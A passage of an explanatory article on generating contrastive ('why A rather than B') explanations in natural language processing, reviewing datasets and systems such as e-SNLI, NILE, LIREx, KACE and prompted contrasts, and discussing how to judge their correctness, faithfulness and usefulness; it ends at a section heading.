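# Generating contrastive explanations in natural language processing and evaluating their correctness, faithfulness and usefulness

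## Generated explanations and the three questions to ask of them

A free-text explanation is a reason for an answer, written in ordinary sentences by a person or a language model. A contrastive explanation is a narrower kind that gives the reason for one answer rather than a particular other one. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, generate such explanations so that people can check a model, find its faults or decide how far to rely on it. A fluent explanation may serve none of these purposes, so there are three questions to ask of it: whether its content is true (correctness), whether it reflects how the model reached the answer (faithfulness), and whether it leaves the reader better off (usefulness).

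### Two tasks with a list of answers

Contrastive explanation is easiest to study when the model picks from a short list of answers, because the list includes the ones it didn't choose.

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it cannot be true, and "neutral" that it may or may not be true. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the example "Two dogs are running through a field." If that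 is true, there must be animals outdoors (entailment), the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick (neutral), and they cannot be sitting on a couch (contradiction).

Annotators often disagree about the labels. When four more workers labelled each of some 57,000 pairs, all five labels agreed for only 58% of them, though at least three agreed for 98%. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they must describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Someone puzzled by the label "contradiction" here probably wants to know why it is not "neutral", which a general defence of "contradiction" might not explain.

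The other task is multiple-choice question answering. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 questions, each with five options, one of them right. Each worker received a concept, such as "river", and three places related to it, such as waterfall, bridge and valley. For each place, the worker wrote a question to which the other two would be wrong answers. For example, one question was where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and the answer was the waterfall. Two more wrong options were then added to each question. The wrong answers are therefore deliberately close to the right one, and they change with every question, whereas inference always has the same three labels.

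Here is a simpler question of the same kind: "Sam has washed and dried the plates. Where does Sam put them?" The options are cupboard, dishwasher and oven. A model answers "cupboard" and gives the explanation "Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard; a dishwasher is for dirty ones."

### Three orders of answering and explaining

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found three types. Highlights mark words in the input, structured explanations follow a set form such as a chain of facts, and free-text explanations have no set form. One of their examples pairs a race dog running on a track with the hypothesis that the dog is running around his yard. A free-text explanation can supply the missing fact that "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", while a highlight can only mark words already in the pair. This freedom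 is also a weakness, because nothing in the free-text format ties the explanation to what the model computed.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the model whose answers need explaining the target model, to distinguish it from the method that explains them. That method may be a separate system applied after training. An explanation that the target model writes for its own answer is a self-explanation.

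Answer and explanation can come in three orders. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *e* for the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets the orders out as probabilities, in substance as follows:

- Predict then explain: the system draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*), then *e* from p(*e* | *x*, *y*). "Cupboard" is already fixed when the first word of the explanation appears, so the explanation cannot have influenced it.
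- Explain then predict: the system draws *e* from p(*e* | *x*), then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *e*). The remark about clean plates comes first and can affect the choice.
- Both together: one model learns p(*e*, *y* | *x*) and produces the pair as a single output.

The last formula allows either order, because a joint distribution can be factored both ways. A model that writes from left to right must still put either the answer or the explanation first. Generating them "together" adds shared training, in which the same parameters learn both to answer and to explain.

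Explain then predict also has a stricter version, in which the predictor receives only the explanation, not the question, so that *y* comes from p(*y* | *e*). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to SNLI and tried this version. It works only if the explanation reveals the answer, which is not guaranteed. For example, "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". In practice, the annotators' wording usually revealed the label, and a classifier that read only the explanations predicted it correctly for 96.83% of the test set.

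Camburu and colleagues could then compare networks that predicted a label before explaining it with networks that explained first. The network that predicted first reached 83.96% label accuracy, almost the same as a network without explanations, but only 34.68% of its explanations were correct in a sample the researchers graded by hand, counting only cases with the right label. The best network that explained first scored 81.71% on labels and 64.27% on explanations. The researchers had also tuned the first network for label accuracy and the second for its explanations, and the second had an extra attention mechanism, without which its explanation score fell to 49.8%. These were small recurrent networks and their scores are now out of date, but the comparison shows that a system can gain on explanations while losing on answers.

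Papers use different names for the orders. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) separates all three, while the survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses two groups and places predict-then-explain with the joint methods.

The difference in naming matters most for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The order of the text makes it explain then predict, but *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* places it among the joint methods because the model sees both the question and the reasoning when it answers. The model could therefore choose "cupboard" from the word "plates" alone, without using the reasoning. Sun points out that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get more answers right, and that a coherent chain may still justify an answer after the fact. The stricter version of explain then predict stops the predictor from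 answering directly from the question, since it sees only the explanation. But the component that writes the explanation could still have leaned towards an answer beforehand and worded the explanation to fit.

### Fact and foil

The idea of a contrastive explanation comes from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to stock food. Both name a real cause, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

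Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. A major finding was that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative that did not happen is called the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

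Lipton proposes that a good answer must cite a difference between the fact and the foil, meaning a cause on the side of the fact that has no counterpart on the side of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979, and Monash had invited him. The invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him too. Lipton rejects two other proposals. Under the exclusion model, one explains the fact and then observes that it ruled out the foil. For the plates this would give "Plates belong in a cupboard, so they do not go in the dishwasher", which gives no information about dishwashers. Lewis himself proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. The Monash invitation would meet this condition even if Oxford had also invited him, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer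 explain the choice. Lipton admits that his own proposal is too simple. It does not settle what counts as a counterpart, or what to do when several differences pull in opposite directions.

For the plates, the fact is "cupboard". When the foil is "dishwasher", the explanation cites the relevant difference, which is that the plates are clean. The part before the semicolon would be a one-sided explanation on its own, because it gives a reason for "cupboard" without mentioning an alternative. The same answer needs a different explanation when the foil is "oven". Dirty plates do not belong in the oven either, so cleanliness no longer helps, and a good explanation would be that ovens are for heating food and cupboards are for keeping dishes.

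Each contrastive explanation can be short, however. Miller, following Lipton, imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the program only needs to mention the six legs, not the eyes or wings. Miller also warns that giving a complete explanation for each label loses this advantage, because the reader then has to find the difference. Working out which foil the person has in mind is often the hard part for a machine. A list of options narrows the possibilities but can still leave more than one. For example, someone who asks "Why the cupboard?" could be thinking of the dishwasher or the oven.

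A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual input, which is an altered version of the question used to see whether the model's answer changes. "Dishwasher" is a foil, while "Sam has not washed the plates yet" is a counterfactual input. Miller similarly distinguishes imagining a different outcome from imagining that a cause had been absent.

Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* considers the question of why a sample of copper burned green. On one view, the question has no satisfactory answer until someone specifies a contrast, such as green rather than yellow, or burning rather than not burning. On the opposing view, a person may want to know where the green comes from with no other colour in mind. Shan concludes that neither side has made its case. The disagreement matters little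 for multiple-choice tasks, because the options supply the foils whether or not all explanation needs them.

### What can be right or wrong with an explanation

An explanation is correct if its content is true and supports the answer, regardless of how the model reached that answer. The explanation about the plates is correct because people do keep clean plates in cupboards and the question states that these plates are clean. People can also write incorrect explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations they had collected from people and found an error rate of 9.62%.

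Faithfulness is whether the explanation matches what led the target model to its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses Camburu's definition, which distinguishes faithfulness from giving a sound argument for the answer, since such an argument has nothing to do with the model's own process. Suppose someone changes the question so that the plates are dirty, and the model still answers "cupboard". The explanation attributed the answer to the plates being clean, but the answer did not depend on that, so the explanation was unfaithful even though it was correct. The model may only have learned that "plates" and "cupboard" often occur together.

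An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. A model might answer "dishwasher" whenever plates come up and explain, "Plates go in the dishwasher." This is a reasonably accurate account of how the model works, but a bad reason to put clean plates in the dishwasher. For someone looking for the model's fault, it is more useful than a correct but unfaithful explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against using a task's correct answers to measure faithfulness, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes too. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something out, so they recommend measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

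An explanation is useful if it helps its reader do something, so its usefulness depends on what the reader is trying to do. A person deciding whether to accept "cupboard" can compare the explanation with the question, see that the plates are clean and accept the answer with good reason. But the same explanation will lead a person trying to predict what the model will do with dirty plates to the wrong prediction.

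A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its answers by marking parts of the input. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the right answers. Yet the marks are unrelated to how the system decides.

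Plausibility is whether an explanation seems convincing to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. "The oven, because its heat keeps clean plates free of germs" sounds somewhat convincing but is a poor reason for putting plates there. People who rate explanations by reading them are best placed to judge plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters cannot judge faithfulness this way, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when much depends on the decision, and may then be the worst possible outcome. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation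 for the model's actual reasons.

In *KACE*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2021) presented a system that writes contrastive explanations for natural language inference. They left its extension to other tasks, such as question answering, and the search for better metrics for explanations to future work.

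## Generating contrastive explanations for natural language inference

KACE (Knowledge-Aware Contrastive Explanation) explains the label that a trained classifier has given to a premise and a hypothesis. It edits the pair until the classifier changes its label, and a language model then explains why the label is A and not B. Chen and colleagues trained it partly on e-SNLI, a collection of human-written explanations for SNLI, and compared it with NILE and LIREx, two systems that write one-sided explanations.

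### The e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI from 6,325 crowd workers. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

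Camburu and colleagues asked workers why a pair had its label and did not mention a foil, so the explanations are one-sided. Some workers merely joined the two sentences with a stock phrase ("Just because ... doesn't mean ..."), so the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In the final version, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment, compared with 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction, partly because workers often justified only one part of an entailed hypothesis.

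In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated explanations into formal logic and checked whether the answer followed from them. They used entailment pairs from e-SNLI and questions from two other datasets. Most of the explanations failed, some because they left out a plausible premise and others because they contained an obvious logical error. A system trained on e-SNLI therefore learns to write sentences that people find natural but that may have logical gaps.

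Still, a shortcut is less likely to produce a correct explanation than a correct label. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to label pairs and another to explain them, showing both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 of the labels were correct, but only about 7 of the explanations were.

### Two one-sided systems

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, each on pairs with only one of the three labels. Each copy therefore learned to generate an explanation supporting its label, whatever the pair. For example, one premise describes families queuing for a ride at an amusement park, and the hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie. The contradiction copy generated an explanation that people cannot be waiting for a ride and a movie at the same time. The entailment copy generated "People are waiting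 to see a movie at an amusement park", which is false. Another model then took all three explanations as input and predicted a label.

Kumar and Talukdar also built a control version, NILE:post-hoc. In it, an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the sentence pair alone, and the system outputs the explanation generated for that label. Chen and colleagues used this version in their comparison.

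Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) objected that a generator given the label will produce a reason for it, true or not, so in *LIREx* they withheld the label from the generator. One model marks the words in the hypothesis that would matter for each label, and GPT-2 writes an explanation around the marked words. Suppose the premise has a man standing on his motorbike and the hypothesis has a man sitting in a car. If "sitting" is marked, the explanation should be that nobody can stand and sit at once, and if "car" is marked, it should be that a motorbike is not a car. A selector picks one of the three explanations, and a final classifier takes it and the sentence pair as input.

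NILE already generates an argument for every label, including the two it rejects. But a contrastive explanation has to give a reason against a rejected label such as "neutral", and an argument for that label doesn't provide one.

### How KACE works

Write *x* for the sentence pair, A for its label and B for the foil. KACE has three stages:

- *r* = Rationales(*x*, A) marks the key phrases *r*.
- *x′* = Reversal(*x*, B, *r*) alters those phrases to make a counterfactual input *x′* with label B.
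- Explanation = Generator(*x′*, *x*, A) writes the contrastive explanation.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the premise "A woman and a young child are making sculptures out of clay" and the hypothesis "A man and woman painting on canvas". The label is "contradiction" and the foil is "neutral". KACE generates a separate explanation for the other foil, "entailment".

The marking stage uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which is trained further on the words that e-SNLI workers highlighted. It compares words across the two sentences and classifies each one as part of a key phrase or not. Here it marks "young child", "making sculptures" and "clay" in the premise, and "man", "painting" and "canvas" in the hypothesis.

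KACE then looks up broader and narrower terms for the marked phrases in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For "painting on canvas" it finds "making something". Substitutions of this kind produce a set of candidates *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, and KACE scores them with a loss, a number that should be as small as possible:

loss = validity + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × diversity

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. The terms are:

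- validity = Σᵢ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), B), where *f* is the trained classifier. This is small when the classifier gives the candidates the foil as their label.
- distance = Σᵢ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*), where dist adds up the changes to the marked phrases. This is small when the candidates stay close to the original.
- diversity = −(1/*k*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ dist(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ). The minus sign rewards candidates that differ from one another.

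The distance term matters for the explanation because a completely new pair of sentences with the label "neutral" would satisfy the validity term, but readers would learn little from comparing it with the original. Diversity is a property of the whole set, although KACE keeps only the best candidate for each foil.

In the example, the winning candidate keeps the premise and changes the hypothesis to "A child and a woman make something." Chen and colleagues wrongly label it "neutral". The premise entails the new hypothesis, because a woman and a child who are making sculptures are making something. The validity term cannot catch such an error because it depends on the classifier's prediction, not the sentences' meaning. The edit also replaces "man" with "child", which is neither a broader nor a narrower term.

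Some of KACE's edits may also have changed the classifier's label through a shortcut. Camburu and colleagues note that "old" is common in SNLI's neutral hypotheses and "nobody" in its contradictory ones, so a classifier can use such words to predict the label. Chen and colleagues list the ten words KACE inserted most often for each of the six possible label changes. "Old" appears only in the two lists for changes to neutral, and "no" only in the two lists for changes to contradiction.

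Next, KACE gathers background knowledge about the marked phrases from ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts, and from dictionary definitions. For the example, it retrieves the facts that sculpture is a type of art, canvas is used for painting on, and clay is used for making sculpture.

Two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 generate the explanation. Both receive the label, the original pair, the counterfactual input and the retrieved knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained the "why A" generator on e-SNLI. They had to collect contrastive explanations from people to train the "why not B" generator, because e-SNLI has none. A later system, CPACE, adapted the approach to question answering.

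### Whether the example rules out "neutral"

For the clay sculptures, the "why contradiction" part is that making sculptures out of clay is different from painting on canvas. The "why not neutral" part is "Making sculptures out of clay is a type of art."

The second sentence is true, but it does not exclude "neutral", which would require showing that the hypothesis cannot be true given the premise. The fact that sculpture is art has no bearing on whether anyone is painting. It would be a good reason for "entailment" if the hypothesis were that a woman and a child are making art. The sentence is nearly identical to the fact from ConceptNet, so the generator may have repeated its input.

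Under Lipton's test, the relevant difference is whether both sentences can be true of one scene. A contrastive explanation could be, for example, "The premise shows a woman and a young child, and a child is not a man, so the hypothesis cannot describe the same people. It would be neutral if it only said that the woman was an artist." LIREx's explanation of this pair, "A young child is not a man", is one-sided, but it comes closer to excluding "neutral" than KACE's sentence does. The phrase "different from" in KACE's first sentence contrasts two activities rather than two labels.

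### The reported results

Two annotators rated explanations for 100 SNLI test pairs. KACE scored 90.5%, LIREx 88.5% and NILE:post-hoc 81.5%. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers using e-SNLI typically compare 50 to 100 explanations manually because automatic scoring is unreliable on this dataset. Chen and colleagues also rejected word-overlap scores.

The two-point lead over LIREx is well within sampling error. Treating each score as a share of 100 items, the standard error of the difference is

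√(0.905 × 0.095 / 100 + 0.885 × 0.115 / 100) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −6.5 to +10.5 points. A comparison on the same items can be more precise than this, but it would not rescue the result. If each rating was a yes or a no, two points correspond to 4 of the 200 ratings. Suppose the systems differed on only those four and KACE won them all. A sign test would still give a probability of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for a split this uneven by chance, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The nine-point lead over NILE:post-hoc is more substantial, though by the first calculation its interval also just includes zero.

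How strictly explanations are judged affects their scores more than the difference between KACE and LIREx does. In Kumar and Talukdar's evaluation of NILE:post-hoc, five raters accepted an average of 81.4 out of 100 explanations, but only 68 were accepted by all five.

The annotators' quality ratings also had little to do with contrast. Chen and colleagues define quality as whether an explanation gives enough essential information for the predicted label. The "why A" part alone can meet this definition, and a second sentence can only add information. The ratings therefore do not measure whether the "why not B" parts excluded B.

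Chen and colleagues also gave the explanations to a classifier as extra input and measured its accuracy. The table combines these accuracies with those from the LIREx paper. BERT-large is a pretrained model similar to RoBERTa.

| Classifier | Explanation it reads | Validation (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | none | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| BERT-large | KACE | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| BERT-large | KACE without counterfactual inputs | 91.4 | 91.6 |
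| BERT-large | KACE with random words replaced instead of key phrases | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| BERT-large | KACE without outside knowledge | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | KACE | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| NILE:post-hoc | none | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| LIREx-base | none | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| Full LIREx | one-sided | 92.2 | 91.9 |

Explanations raised BERT-large's test accuracy by 0.8 points, but its validation accuracy by only 0.2. Counterfactual inputs, which were meant to supply the contrast, contributed least, adding 0.3 points on the test set and 0.1 on the validation set. The test gain is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 0.4 points with about 10,000 test pairs. Removing outside knowledge lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so much of the benefit may have come from the facts in ConceptNet.

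The comparison with one-sided systems is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues present NILE:post-hoc and LIREx-base as "why A" systems, but the classifier in both receives no explanation. LIREx-base is the baseline for Zhao and Vydiswaran's full system, which does give its classifier one-sided explanations. That full system reached 91.87%, level with KACE's 91.9%, using RoBERTa-base, a smaller model than BERT-large. Isolating the effect of contrast would require giving the same classifier one-sided and contrastive explanations in turn, and Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

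Several gains reported in their text also differ from their tables. The lead over NILE is 0.6 points in the abstract but 0.4 in the table. The lead of RoBERTa-large over LIREx-base is 1.0 point in the text but 0.5 in the table. They describe their results as a new state of the art, but their best test score of 92.1% only matches that of CA-MTL, an earlier system in the same table.

Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the explanations were good. An explanation might help the classifier by adding a fact it lacked, however poorly that fact explained the label. Its wording might also reveal the label, a problem known as label leakage. Conversely, a perfect explanation would not improve accuracy on a pair that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

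Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They changed words to reverse the opinion, for example "fascinating" to "boring", and added the altered reviews to the training data of a smaller BERT model. Its accuracy on altered reviews rose from 86.1% to 95.1%, a gain of 9.0 points (reported as 11.0 in the paper's text). On ordinary reviews it fell from 90.2% to 88.5%. The experiment tested counterfactual inputs as training data and involved no written explanations. The same procedure produced the altered reviews for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that procedure's edits.

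### The claim of faithfulness

Chen and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations provide "more faithful information" than one-sided ones, but they report no test of faithfulness. The design of KACE gives little reason to assume it, because KACE predicts first and explains afterwards, using generators separate from the classifier.

Only the counterfactual input connects the explanation to the classifier. If the classifier switches from "contradiction" to "neutral" when the hypothesis becomes "A child and a woman make something", that is a fact about its behavior, even though "neutral" is the wrong label. Readers would learn something about the classifier from an explanation that included this change. But the generator isn't required to include it, and the printed sentence about sculpture and art leaves it out.

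Kumar and Talukdar had already tested a system of this kind, NILE, by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair. The accuracy of one version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. It had apparently used an explanation's wording to identify the label it argued for, and ignored the reason it gave. After they trained the system to score mismatched explanations lower, the same replacement cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels. The predictions now depended on the content of the explanations, though Kumar and Talukdar warn that other shortcuts could remain.

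Much later, Rastogi (2026) tested "why not B" directly in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Rastogi asked language models to choose between films or people described in short profiles, and to say what was missing from a profile they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one case, a model had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death to the profile, but not when the added sentence was irrelevant and of similar length.

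Across three models choosing among four options, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options. About 32% of the specific reasons were incorrect because the profile contained what the model had called missing. So a stated reason for rejecting an answer can matter to the choice, but this has to be tested for each model and task.

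### Finding the contrast inside the model

One can also look for the contrast in the classifier itself. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that a neural classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, the vector *h*, before choosing a label. Each label has its own vector of weights *w*, and the label's score is the product *w*ᵀ*h*. The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when *u*ᵀ*h* is above zero, where

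*u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil).

Only the part of *h* that lies along *u* can affect this preference, because anything at right angles to *u* raises or lowers both scores equally. Jacovi and colleagues keep that part and discard the rest:

*C*(*h*) = (*uu*ᵀ / *u*ᵀ*u*) *h*.

To find out which features of the input matter for the contrast, they remove a feature and compare the label probabilities before (*p*) and after (*q*):

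δ = *p*(fact) / [*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)] − *q*(fact) / [*q*(fact) + *q*(foil)].

Suppose a model gives entailment 0.60, neutral 0.20 and contradiction 0.20, and removing a feature changes these to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Against neutral, δ is 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22, but against contradiction it is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The feature increased the model's preference for entailment over neutral but did not change its preference for entailment over contradiction.

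Real classifiers behave similarly. Jacovi and colleagues studied a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI, which resembles SNLI but has more varied texts. Such models tend to predict entailment when all the content words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Removing information about this overlap gave a δ of 0.433 when entailment was contrasted with neutral, but 0.006 when it was contrasted with contradiction. This matches the data, where 63.7% of the pairs with full overlap are entailments, 29.6% are contradictions and 6.7% are neutral. In another experiment, they added a negation to hypotheses without changing their meaning. The negation favored contradiction mainly over entailment (0.195) and much less over neutral (0.051).

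This method can reveal reasons that KACE would be unlikely to give, because KACE's generators learned from people who were justifying correct labels. For example, a model may have chosen entailment over neutral because the premise and hypothesis share words, even though that is a poor reason for the label.

The drawback is that readers must interpret numbers or highlighted words. Someone must also think of a feature, such as overlap, before testing it, unless the features are words in the input. The technique for removing overlap erases only information that a linear classifier can detect in the model's final representation, so a δ near zero does not prove that the model ignored the feature in earlier layers.

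### Whether people's reasons change with the foil

The case for contrastive explanations rests partly on the claim that people explain things this way. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They asked some annotators why a biography described, for example, a surgeon, and others why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography, answering by marking words in the text.

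Naming a foil reduced the average number of marked words from eight to four. In one biography of a surgeon, annotators marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. This fits the theory, since a medical degree does not distinguish a surgeon from a physician.

Yet people given different questions agreed about as well as people given the same question. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between the two questions ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, similar to the values within each question. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

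That conclusion is reasonable for the choice of words, but kappa is a coarse measure of the difference. If one person marks eight words in a 60-word biography and another, who has been given a foil, marks four of those eight, kappa is about 0.63. This is within the observed range, even though the second person left out half of the first person's reasons. The smaller number of words suggests that people do become more selective when they know the foil.

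The models' explanations changed less. Eberle and colleagues scored how important each word was to a model's choice, with and without a foil, and the two sets of scores matched the human markings about equally well. For films rated positive or negative, the two sets were almost identical, probably because two labels allow only one possible foil. Eberle and colleagues expect larger differences where there are many labels with similar meanings. They also caution that their annotators justified a label they were given, which may differ from how people reach a decision.

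Marking words is also a narrower task than writing an explanation. In the clay sculpture example, a person could mark "child" and "man" for either foil, but would need different sentences to explain why the pair is not neutral and why it is not an entailment. The researchers also supplied the foil in this experiment. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) found no earlier work on whether language models infer the same foil as people when the question leaves it out. KACE avoids this problem by explaining the label against every foil, which is practical with three labels but leaves the reader to pick out the relevant explanation.

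## Generating contrastive explanations for question answering

In natural language inference, the foil is always one of the two remaining labels. Multiple-choice questions each have their own options, and open questions have none, so a system that explains answers must work out the relevant difference for each question. For an open question, it must first find a foil.

KACE's "why not B" generator was trained on the same few labels throughout, but a question-answering system's training data may never have included "dishwasher" as a foil. The system needs general knowledge about dishwashers and cupboards to explain why clean plates go in the cupboard rather than the dishwasher.

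Question answering also has more contrasts to explain than natural language inference. A set of *n* options contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the three inference labels form 3 pairs, while the five options of a CommonsenseQA question form 10.

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) notes that some CommonsenseQA questions have several correct or nearly identical options. A foil for such a question can also be correct, so there may be no true reason to reject it, and a system that has to give a reason will make one up.

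### Filling in a comparison

In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) generated contrasts without training a model on explanations. They used Winogrande, where the task is to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two things it names, and PIQA, where the task is to choose between two ways of doing a practical job. In one example, someone has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants a sweeter snack and eats the ___. The explanation is "Peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet."

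To study how people explain such answers, the researchers first had ten annotators answer 100 questions and give their reasons in any form. The annotators explicitly compared the two options for 76% of the Winogrande questions and 64% of the PIQA questions. Eberle and colleagues found weaker signs of contrast when people marked words in biographies, but their annotators did not have two options side by side.

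Three more annotators then explained, for 250 questions, why one answer was more likely than the other. Paranjape and colleagues turned the phrasings that appeared at least ten times into templates, such as "P are ___ while Q are ___" and "Q takes longer to ___ than P". In a further check on 100 questions, annotators could use one of the templates in over 82% of cases.

The system works as follows:

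1. It puts a neutral word, such as a pronoun, into the gap in the question, so that the text does not reveal the answer.
2. It inserts the two options into a template, giving "Peanuts are ___ while raisins are ___".
3. The explainer, a language model trained to fill gaps (T5 or BART), supplies "salty" and "sweet".
4. A second language model, GPT2-XL, reads the question with the explanation and chooses an answer.

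For the last step, write *c*ₐ for the question with answer *a* in the gap, *e* for an explanation and *k* for the length of the two together. The score is the average log-probability of the text:

φ(*a*, *e*) = (1/*k*) log P(*c*ₐ followed by *e*).

The system fills several templates for each question and combines their scores, so that the probability of *a* is proportional to Σᵢ exp φ(*a*, *e*ᵢ). This is a form of explain-then-predict, and the explainer is not given the answer. The sentence about peanuts and raisins gives a difference between the options, and it would be the same if the person had wanted something salty. The reader has to connect that difference with the question.

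Without training on the task, GPT2-XL answered 54.8% of the Winogrande questions correctly on its own and 60.3% with contrasts from the largest explainer. The contrasts raised its accuracy on PIQA from 62.6% to 73.4%. Self-talk, an earlier method in which a model asks and answers general questions such as what something is used for, reached 55.1% on Winogrande and 69.5% on PIQA. After training on the task, the gains from contrasts shrank to 1.7 points on Winogrande and 3.8 on PIQA.

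Crowd workers found the contrastive explanations helpful more often than the self-talk explanations, by 42.8% to 22.5% on Winogrande and by 32.8% to 27.7% on PIQA. The lead in factual correctness was only 43.0% to 40.8% on Winogrande and 39.4% to 38.8% on PIQA, although Paranjape and colleagues describe an overwhelming preference that extends to factual correctness. The sample came from questions that the system had answered correctly with contrastive explanations and wrongly without them. So even where an explanation seemed to have corrected the answer, raters considered fewer than half of the explanations factual. In one example, two men differ over eating menudo, a dish made with intestine, and the explainer described one as a vegetarian and the other as a carnivore.

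The sentences' fixed form makes it easy to test whether the contrast affects the answer. Paranjape and colleagues swapped the two options within each explanation, producing, for example, "Raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". Raters agreed that the swapped version made the other answer more likely in 66.9% of Winogrande cases and 59.4% of PIQA cases. Many of GPT2-XL's answers should therefore have changed if it relied fully on the contrast, but with the largest explainer, its accuracy on Winogrande fell only from 60.3% to 57.6%. The model made some use of the contrast, but most of its accuracy did not depend on it.

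In another test, they hid the names of the options from a model trained on Winogrande. It scored 63.2% without explanations and 70.4% with them, compared with 79.1% when it could see the names. So the explanations contained useful information, though a model that can see the options may not need it.

The templates compare only two things at a time. For CommonsenseQA, the researchers therefore split each question's five answer options into ten pairs and chose the final answer by a vote over the pairwise results. This lets the method handle more than two options, but in this test the explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.1%.

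### Reasons against every wrong option

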